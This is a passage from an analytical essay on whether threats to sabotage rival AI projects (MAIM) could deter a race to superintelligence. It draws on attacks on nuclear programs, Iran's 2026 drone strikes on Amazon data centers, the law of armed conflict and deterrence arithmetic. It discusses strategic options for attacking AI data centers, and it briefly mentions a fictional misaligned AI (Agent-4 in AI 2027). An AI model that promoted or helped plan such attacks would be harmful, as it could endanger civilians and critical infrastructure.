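Part of the reason is technical. The American cyberattacks fail, and each government has less to fear from hackers as security improves. DeepCent's main campus is also beside a nuclear power plant, so cutting its power would mean attacking the plant, and a stray missile could cause a radiation accident. This is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

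The governments also make poor use of their threats. The US launches its cyberattacks in retaliation for a theft and declares no condition that DeepCent could meet to avoid more. China can't respond to the contingency plan for bombing unless it knows about it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that ambiguous threats can deter, citing American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But Beijing's vague threats in the slowdown ending don't stop the American president from racing.

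In the race ending, the General Secretary offers only concessions. By the autumn of 2027, a Chinese government following the MAIM strategy could instead have named full automation of AI research as its red line, demanded inspections, and openly disrupted one American data center to show that it was serious.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, and they compare the risk a government might then accept to the one Kennedy took in the Cuban missile crisis. But if China's leaders had tolerated months of largely automated research at OpenBrain, an American president might not believe a later threat to attack.

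## Attacks on nuclear programs as a precedent

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programs since the Second World War. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq is a less encouraging precedent. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly built up a much larger weapons program, and in 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq did not have.

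| | Aim | Physical damage | Estimated delay | Target's response | Did war follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Keep Iraq from getting plutonium | One reactor destroyed | Between nothing and 15 years | A bigger, secret program | Not between Israel and Iraq |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Slow Iran's enrichment without a war | About 1,000 centrifuges | Probably months | New centrifuges, then hacking of its own | No |
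| Iraq, 2003 | Disarm Iraq and remove its government | No active program to damage | None | Defeat, then a long insurgency | The attack was a war |
| Iran, from June 2025 | Keep Iran from getting a bomb | Main enrichment sites badly damaged | Several months to a few years, for the 2025 strikes | Missile attacks and a ban on inspecting the bombed sites | Yes, twice |

### Osirak

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq the research reactor known as Osirak, and Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first tried sabotage, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. In 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging the reactor cores before delivery. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it started operating. The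 raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not strike back at the time.

How much time Israel gained depends on how soon the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, France 4, Iraq's scientists about 2 and the CIA about 1. Even the most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so by these estimates Iraq would have needed between seven and a half months and five years to produce enough for its first. It would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked at the reactor and filed daily reports. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. Reiter thinks France would have noticed and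 stopped supplying fuel.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter thinks the raid caused no substantial delay and may have sped up Iraq's program. Afterwards Saddam brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

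The best defense Reiter found of the raid is Jeremy Tamsett's. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to finish before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter answers that Tamsett credits the reactor with 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq also had not worked out how to design a bomb by 1991, so it probably would have had no weapon by then even without the raid.

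Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and took a position between the two views. She found that the raid triggered a new covert weapons program but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. Saddam had wanted a bomb before 1981, but her study, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized".

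Her account fits the evidence best, though nobody can say how much of the program's growth the raid caused. Iraq had been at war with Iran for less than nine months when Israel attacked, and that war, which lasted until 1988, would have given Saddam a strong reason to want a bomb even without the raid.

Israel's other peacetime raid had a clearer result. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped to build. Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate and is not known to have tried again. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests why Iraq and Syria might differ from a more advanced target. A state at the beginning of its research may decide that rebuilding is not worth it. A state that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent.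 The leading American and Chinese AI companies would be among the more advanced targets.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted it. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm probably got in on a USB drive. It looked for particular industrial controllers, briefly changed the speed of the centrifuges they ran, and then waited weeks before doing it again. Meanwhile it fed normal readings to the operators, who could see that machines were breaking but couldn't tell why.

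The political scientist Jon Lindsay examined the results in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The attackers could presumably have broken many more machines at once, but that would have revealed the sabotage. Saboteurs who need to stay hidden have to limit the damage they do, which makes covert sabotage less likely to stop an AI project.

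Lindsay also disputed the popular idea that cyber weapons help the weak against the strong. Stuxnet needed years of work, detailed intelligence on the plant and probably a set of real centrifuges to practice on. Few states could manage that. He thinks hacking appeals most to governments already deterred from using force by the risk of war. Stuxnet did not lead to war, but American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on American banks and on the state oil company Saudi Aramco, where hackers wiped about 30,000 computers.

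Isolation would not fully protect DeepCent's campus in AI 2027 from a worm of this kind. But Natanz ran thousands of identical, fragile machines in the same way for years, while an AI company changes its software constantly. The attackers' information would therefore go out of date much sooner. Lindsay's argument also depends on expert labor being scarce. If AI agents can do in a day what took a team of specialists months, a weaker state might build its own Stuxnet, though it would still need someone to get it into the building.

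### The invasion of Iraq

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. But Iraq had abandoned that program after the 1991 war. American analysts had mistakenly concluded that aluminum tubes Iraq was buying for artillery rockets were centrifuge parts. International inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but the United States did not give them the extra months they wanted.

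The Iraq War killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops, and it did not delay a nuclear program. Lawfare, an American national security publication, notes that the contested evidence for the war also produced a serious international backlash.

Saddam was partly to blame. He left other governments unsure whether he still had such weapons because he wanted Iran to think he might. AI companies have a similar but weaker incentive to exaggerate, since investors and customers reward claims of rapid progress. A foreign intelligence service that believed an exaggerated claim could recommend attacking a project that had no decisive capability.

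Braut-Hegghammer sees three options for an attacker that has gained time with a strike: more strikes, containment or regime change. She thinks all three went badly in Iraq after the 1991 war: bombing achieved little, containment fell apart, and overthrowing the government was a disaster. Her view of containment may be too harsh, because inspectors and sanctions had kept Iraq from rebuilding its nuclear program, even if political support for them was fading and the US government did not believe they had worked.

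### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders on June 13, 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) describes this as a preventive war, meant to strike Iran while it was weak. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the United States bombed Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz on June 22. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and responded to the American bombing by striking the Al Udeid air base in Qatar. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, interprets the Al Udeid strike as a signal that a longer war would hurt the United States and its Arab allies. A ceasefire followed after twelve days of war.

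Early intelligence reports estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by several months or, at best, a few years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The bombs had wrecked enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran knew what had happened to its stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Vice President JD Vance said the goal was to bury the material. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites a report that the top U.S. general told senators that U.S. forces could not destroy the deepest facilities at Isfahan.

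Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, calls the strikes a major gamble that ended a dangerous situation in which Iran was stockpiling enriched uranium and resuming weapons-related research. He thinks the strikes might strengthen Iranians who want a bomb, but might equally help those who prefer to stop just short of building one.

The peace lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel began a much larger war on February 28, 2026. This time they hoped to bring down Iran's government by killing its leaders. Ifri, a French think tank, concludes that the campaign failed in that central aim despite an unprecedented mastery of airpower. Iran's retaliation hit targets in the Gulf states, including commercial data centers. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, but by September the war was escalating again, according to Al-Monitor's *Could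 Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

In late October Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said he had seen no evidence that Iran had repaired the nuclear facilities damaged in either year, the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports. So the bombing has held back enrichment at the known sites for well over a year, though it has meant repeated fighting. Grossi's inspectors, however, can't get into those sites. Their estimate of the uranium stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day Israel first attacked, and they can no longer establish its size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA is also worried about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. The National's *IAEA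 expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that from 2023 to 2025, Iran became less secure as its nuclear abilities grew. It was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but had nothing it could use to deter them. A state close to superintelligence would have the same problem Iran had before the attacks, except that the United States and China already have nuclear weapons to protect them while they build it.

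### How often states attack, and whom

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Serious consideration required evidence such as a leader authorising a strike, a cabinet-level official arguing for one in private, or a government asking another for help with one. A companion study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), counts 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. All but two, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, took place during ongoing wars or the long confrontation with Iraq after 1991.

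Fuhrmann also describes about ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear program but did not. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s, but the United States was not interested.

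A state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or consider doing so, if the two had previously been in violent conflict, the target's government was highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests were opposed. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. Their statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so this finding may not apply to AI powers that have them. It is also hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own account of individual cases, in which the United States refrained from attacking China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences.

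Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). They thought an attack was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Iran had no history of open war with Israel or the United States. Both countries attacked in 2025. The findings still held up fairly well, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. Their warning that secret and scattered sites would limit what an attack could achieve seems to have held up even better.

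These statistics give more reason to expect an American attack on a Chinese AGI project than a Chinese attack on an American one, which is the main concern in most of the AGI scenarios. China is autocratic, its interests conflict with Washington's, and the two countries fought each other in Korea. The United States is a democracy, and according to Fuhrmann no state has bombed the nuclear facilities of a democracy without nuclear weapons. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict over early nuclear programs, finds that such conflict is more likely when the target starts out much weaker, and that a rising state drawing level with its rival is not especially dangerous. Both findings are compatible with Fuhrmann's.

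These patterns come from a small number of cases, and a few states, mainly Israel, Iraq, Iran and the United States, carried out most of the attacks. It is easy to imagine a frightened Chinese government becoming an exception to them.

*Attacking the Atom* finds that the peacetime raids modestly delayed the targeted programs and that the wartime raids had less effect, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. Attacks worked best when they came long before the target was close to a weapon, but that is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case and, in an AI race, the least evidence of a threat.

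### Why nobody bombed China's program

The two cases most like an AI race are attacks that never happened. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force to keep China from getting the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev on whether the Soviets would act against China or accept American action, but Khrushchev did not take up the idea. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much and that bombing would only delay China's program. By September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers preferred to let China test its bomb, which it did the next month.

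American officials were right to doubt their information about China's nuclear program. Their analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant they thought was not ready. An air raid planned on their estimates could have left out that plant, the most important target.

The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China had nuclear weapons by then, though few that could reach Soviet cities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration made its disapproval known. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and they agreed to border talks.

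The Soviet threat probably influenced China but did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. Johnson could accept a Chinese bomb in 1964 because, as the State Department reasoned, the United States would still be far stronger the day after the test. A government that believed superintelligence would be decisive would find it hard to reason the same way.

### What changes when the target is a data center

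Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than the states that attacked them, and none had nuclear weapons. No state has struck the central weapons program of a nuclear-armed great power. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. Ukraine's drones hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had little to lose. Neither case is much evidence of what would happen if China bombed a data-center campus in Texas in peacetime.

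Attackers of nuclear programs also had years to think. Israel had six years between the French sale and the raid, whereas in AI 2027 only about seven months pass between the theft of Agent-2 and the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned. A government with so little time would have to rely on plans and intelligence it already had.

The short timescale also makes small delays more valuable. Delaying a nuclear program by a year is disappointing if the target gets its bomb anyway, but in the race ending of AI 2027, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027. If China could delay OpenBrain by a year without retaliation, DeepCent would lead it by nine months. The United States could restore equality by delaying DeepCent by nine months, however, and other American companies would still be running. An attacker gains a lasting advantage only if it can do more damage than it suffers,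 which was easy for Israel in 1981 and would be very hard for China.

Iran protected Fordow by building it inside a mountain. Data centers are hard to bury, but a government could make them harder to destroy by spreading them out. Dolzikova (2025), in *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, likewise recommends dispersing nuclear power plants, so that an attacker has to hit more targets to achieve much.

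Model weights are even easier to hide than Iran's missing uranium, since the 3 terabytes that China steals in AI 2027 would fit on a portable drive. Bombing a data center would therefore destroy the chips but leave the model intact somewhere else. Losing the chips would still do more damage than losing a centrifuge hall, because a model can't run without chips, while enriched uranium remains useful after the centrifuges are gone.

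Attacks have also made nuclear programs harder to monitor. After 1981, Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone, while Jafar's scientists worked at sites the inspectors never saw. Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed facilities in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to open their data centers to one another, but a government that had just lost a data center to sabotage would probably suspect the inspectors of picking the target for the next attack.

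## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, hit two commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, reports that a third data center, in Bahrain, was damaged the same day. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. Tech Policy Press calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

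### Damage and recovery

Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure in the UAE. Amazon took nearly 36 hours to confirm that they were drones, The Stack reports. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from fire-fighting systems caused further damage.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers up to 100 kilometers apart. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, the others take over its work. The drones disabled two of the three UAE zones and impaired one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard backup plans failed because zones were lost simultaneously. Those plans work well against accidents, which rarely stop two zones at once, but an enemy can attack several zones together.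 If each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together about one day in nine years.

Basic AWS services for computing, storage and databases stopped working. Tech Policy Press lists outages at three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem. Residents could not pay for taxis, access their bank accounts or order food, according to Responsible Statecraft. The disruption stayed in the region, unlike earlier software faults at AWS that caused outages around the world (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

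The physical damage took much longer to repair than a software fault would have. Two days after the strikes, Amazon reported progress on its UAE sites. By April 30 it expected repairs to take several months and had stopped billing customers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On September 15 it gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

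The damage in Bahrain had also grown, probably because of later attacks. Early reports described one impaired availability zone, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) describes damage to several, more than the region's backup arrangements could withstand.

### Whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site

Amazon said a drone had struck close to its Bahrain facility, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the site deliberately. The accounts are compatible if Iran aimed at the building and missed. Iran might also have claimed accidental damage as deliberate, since that would make its weapons look accurate and its threats more serious.

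There is less doubt that Iran meant to hit the data centers in the UAE. RUSI thinks this highly likely, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is large. RUSI leaves open whether Iran's surviving leaders gave the order or a junior commander acted alone, and considers the answer largely irrelevant to the strategic effects. The answer matters more for deterrence, because a threat that frightens a head of state may do little to restrain an officer whose superiors are dead or out of contact. In 1962, for example, a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's authorization.

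### Iran's reasons

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed the attack and said it had struck Amazon for supporting the American military. State media argued that the sites were legitimate targets because American forces used AI models hosted on AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

Several news organisations had reported that American forces used Claude in the campaign against Iran, but it was not necessarily running in the buildings Iran hit. According to a legal analysis cited in the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, the United States normally keeps military data on its own territory or bases. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted any military computing.

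RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. It suggests three other motives, which could have operated together:

- Iran wanted to impose costs, by frightening investors away from the Gulf and hurting the technology companies that support the American stock market.
- It hoped to learn something about the military's use of the cloud by watching what failed.
- It wanted to disrupt ordinary life and so bring the war home to people in the Gulf.

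None of these involves slowing the development of AI. Iran objected to AI that its enemies were already using against it. In the AGI scenarios, the Chinese government would attack because of what the next model might do, which is harder to prove.

### Further threats and attacks

About ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what it called enemy technology infrastructure, including the offices and facilities of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In April the Guard threatened a longer list of American companies and warned their employees to leave their workplaces, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Days later the Guard threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

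Noon Post, citing Bloomberg, reports that Israel and the United States also struck two data centers in Tehran in the early weeks of the war, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard. The report is second-hand and gives few details about what the data centers were used for. If it is right, two nuclear-armed states have now bombed data centers, though in a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

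The April 8 ceasefire paused the attacks, but fighting resumed in July. On July 21 Iranian media said the Guard had destroyed Amazon's central facility in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Three days later the Guard said it had destroyed the last Amazon data center building there, according to RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency. When TechSpot reported the first claim, neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed it. Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain had already been offline for months, so the continued outage could not confirm either claim.

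Iran described the July 21 attack as retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction. A cloud site that was no longer working may have been an attractive target, because Iran could announce the destruction of something famous and American while doing little further harm. In the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, by contrast, a strike on a data center is meant to warn its owner to stop a particular AI project.

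### Protecting data centers from the air

Data centers have fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders, but few have had any protection against air attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie researcher, told the Financial Times that an attack can also knock a data center offline without hitting the server halls.

The UAE's air defenses protected it only partially. Asia Times (2026) cautions against treating the strikes as a new kind of war, because Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at targets in the country and the defenders intercepted the vast majority. If Iran fired 2,000 weapons and defenders stopped 95 percent, 100 would still get through. Airports and military bases can often resume work after one hit, but fire and water easily damage the electronics in a data center.

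The UAE has since reconsidered its largest AI project, a 5-gigawatt campus that it announced with the United States in 2025. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, describes a likely change from one 26-square-kilometer site to a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering:

- interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles
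- blast-resistant concrete
- more backup power and cooling
- putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains

Reuters could not determine how close these plans were to approval, how much they would cost or how long they would delay construction. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will apparently stay where it is, with added protection against air attacks.

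Each of these measures has a drawback for AI developers. Spreading chips across a country would make training one large model less efficient, though it would matter little to a bank. Tunnels suit stored data better than training clusters, which generate a lot of heat. This may be why officials considered putting military data inside mountains, but not the whole campus.

Commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so a data center company must either buy war-risk cover or pay for any damage that defenses fail to prevent. Insurers can withdraw war-risk cover quickly, as they did for Gulf tankers in 2026.

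Iran may have slowed the UAE's AI plans without hitting an AI campus. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by September OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi complex, where officials expected it to take a fifth of the capacity. Price, export licences or OpenAI's finances could also explain the delay. But after drone strikes on data centers in the UAE, a company deciding where to put billions of dollars' worth of chips has good reason to take a public threat seriously.

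The US response is less informative because American forces were already bombing Iran when the drones struck. The government never had to decide whether damage to an American company's data centers justified going to war, as it would if China attacked one in peacetime. The Gulf governments had lobbied against the war and reportedly did not take part in the talks that produced the April ceasefire, although the damaged sites were on their territory.

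### When a data center is a lawful target

Iran's strikes began an international armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, as Just Security points out, so the law of armed conflict applied to the strikes. A treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilian objects, meaning everything that is not a military objective. Just Security explains in a separate article that this rule also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

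A commercial data center is normally civilian. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), it may become a military objective if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, an attacker must take precautions to limit civilian harm and may not cause harm that would be excessive compared with that advantage.

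Cloud computing makes these tests hard to apply. One building may host a bank's systems, a hospital's records and an army's targeting software, and cloud companies do not publish which customers use which site. RUSI adds that customers' work can move between sites with little interruption. If an army's software can move abroad in minutes, bombing the building gains the attacker little, while civilians may lose services and data for months.

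Specialists disagree about the legal status of the Gulf sites. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Scholars interviewed by The Intercept (2026) emphasise that cloud infrastructure can lose its civilian protection when a military uses it. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should not count as lawful targets, but also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming targets in future.

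Iran's explanation weakens its legal case. Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy forces. The law requires an attacker to do what it feasibly can to verify that a target is military before firing. A strike carried out to learn a target's role does not meet that requirement.

A frontier AI company could lose its legal protection from attack more easily than a bank's cloud provider could. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns technology companies that they face growing risks of both attack and legal liability in conflict zones. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, works closely with the Pentagon, and "purpose" in the legal test for a military objective covers intended future use. In a war, China could therefore argue that a campus training a model for military research was a military objective before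 the model was finished. In peacetime, China would first need a legal basis for using force. Self-defense normally requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and a rival's training run is neither.

### From Gulf cloud sites to AI campuses

The length of the outage is a reason to doubt that states will limit themselves to hacking. By Dean's figures, the most effective cyber sabotage in *AI 2027* delays DeepCent by about three weeks. Drones that cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars each helped put Amazon sites out of action for more than six months. OpenBrain's lead is only two or three months for most of 2027, so a government that wanted to close the gap would find physical attack far more tempting than hacking.

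But Amazon had to make its repairs in a war zone, where new equipment could be hit too, and it could serve customers from other regions in the meantime. A government in an AI race would spend whatever it took to reopen a damaged campus. An attacker would also have to hit more than one campus to cause a long delay. A company that lost one of five equal campuses would keep 80 percent of its compute. If that compute would otherwise double every year, the loss would put the company about four months behind. Its research would probably fall behind by less, because it could use its remaining chips for its most important experiments.

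A training run would be harder to move than a banking app. Developers regularly save copies of a model in training, so they might lose only hours of progress if they had kept a copy elsewhere. But they would need several hundred thousand chips to continue. The head of one AWS partner company told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce, so a cluster that size is unlikely to be idle. Developers would have to take chips from their customers or other projects, or ask the government to take them from competitors, as the president does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

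Distance is another difficulty for China, because Memphis is far from any Chinese launcher, while the Gulf is within easy reach of Iran's drones. China could fire long-range missiles, which American officers might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack, or smuggle in drones, as Ukraine did in Russia. Either would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The UAE and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, and Iran struck them when its leader was dead and its cities were under attack, so it had much less to lose than a Chinese government at peace would.

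Winter-Levy calls the Gulf strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and does not expect later ones to stay in the Middle East. His prediction is most convincing for wars that have already begun. Once two countries are bombing each other, a data center that helps run the enemy's forces is an obvious target, whatever either side thinks about AGI. CFG's "Arms race" scenario is therefore closer to the Gulf strikes than *AI 2027*, in which the Pentagon plans to bomb Chinese data centers before a war. In CFG's scenario, China's strikes come only during a war over Taiwan. Even if Beijing meant only to disrupt the AI that American forces were using, US officials who believed superintelligence was months away might conclude that China was trying to win the AI race by force.

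## Would threats of sabotage keep the peace? Critics and replies

Iran bombed Amazon's data centers during a war, so its strikes are weak evidence of whether a threat of sabotage would stop a government from racing to superintelligence in peacetime. Nobody has a more relevant case, so MAIM's critics and defenders argue mainly from logic and comparisons with nuclear weapons. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published objections in March 2025, the month the proposal appeared. Others came from MIRI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote for AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics that September.

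### When an attack would pay

A threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if the government making it would attack when a rival is about to build superintelligence and hold back the rest of the time. A simple rule shows how hard it is to get both. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is truly close, *s* the chance that sabotage works, *d* the loss that successful sabotage avoids, and *r* the expected cost of retaliation. An attack pays when

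*q* × *s* × *d* > *r*.

The table sets *d* at 100, for a country that expects to lose its independence, and shows how high *q* must be for an attack to be worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative.

| Expected cost of retaliation (*r*) | Sabotage works half the time | Sabotage works one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 80% | Never pays |
| 60 | Never pays | Never pays |

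A hidden cyberattack might have an *r* of 10 or less, because the victim may not know whom to punish. If the attack had an even chance of success, a government should launch it once it saw more than a 20 percent chance that its rival was close. Even if the government's estimates were accurate, nearly four in five of the attacks it launched just above that threshold would be false alarms, hitting projects that were not close.

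A missile strike might have an *r* of 40, so a government would need to be more than 80 percent sure. The rival can work this out too and may doubt that any foreign intelligence service will ever be that confident, which makes the threat of a missile strike hard to believe. MAIM needs an attack whose consequences for the attacker are mild enough to make the threat believable but serious enough to prevent a launch on a hunch.

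The rule covers a single decision, but real governments would face the same choice many times and learn from each other's responses. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) therefore models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China.

### Seeing how close a rival is

Arnold argues in an essay for AI Frontiers that governments would both raise false alarms and miss real threats. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that put China ahead. Chips and data centers are easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less money and infrastructure than its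 American rivals. More spying might help, but a rival that discovers a break-in can't easily tell whether the spies came to monitor its progress or steal its work. Each government might then strike early because it expected the other to.

To see how good the intelligence would have to be, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close in a given year. An intelligence service raises the alarm in 80 percent of the cases where the rival is close, and in 10 percent of the cases where it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival really is close is

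(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 percent.

That would justify the less drastic attack but not the missile strike. To reach 80 percent, the service would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10 percent to about 1 percent without missing any more real cases.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on one another and fear sudden breakthroughs even if nobody had proposed a deterrence strategy, and that inspections would reduce the uncertainty.

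MAIM's proponents are right about the source of the fear, but their remedy may arrive too late. David Abecassis of MIRI points out that their argument is circular. They expect the threat of attack to win inspection rights, but a government needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Until inspections begin, a government that adopts MAIM will be preparing attacks based on guesses.

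### Drawing a red line

Even a government with perfect information would have to decide what to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this red line leaves almost no margin for error, because a recursion might be over in days or weeks.

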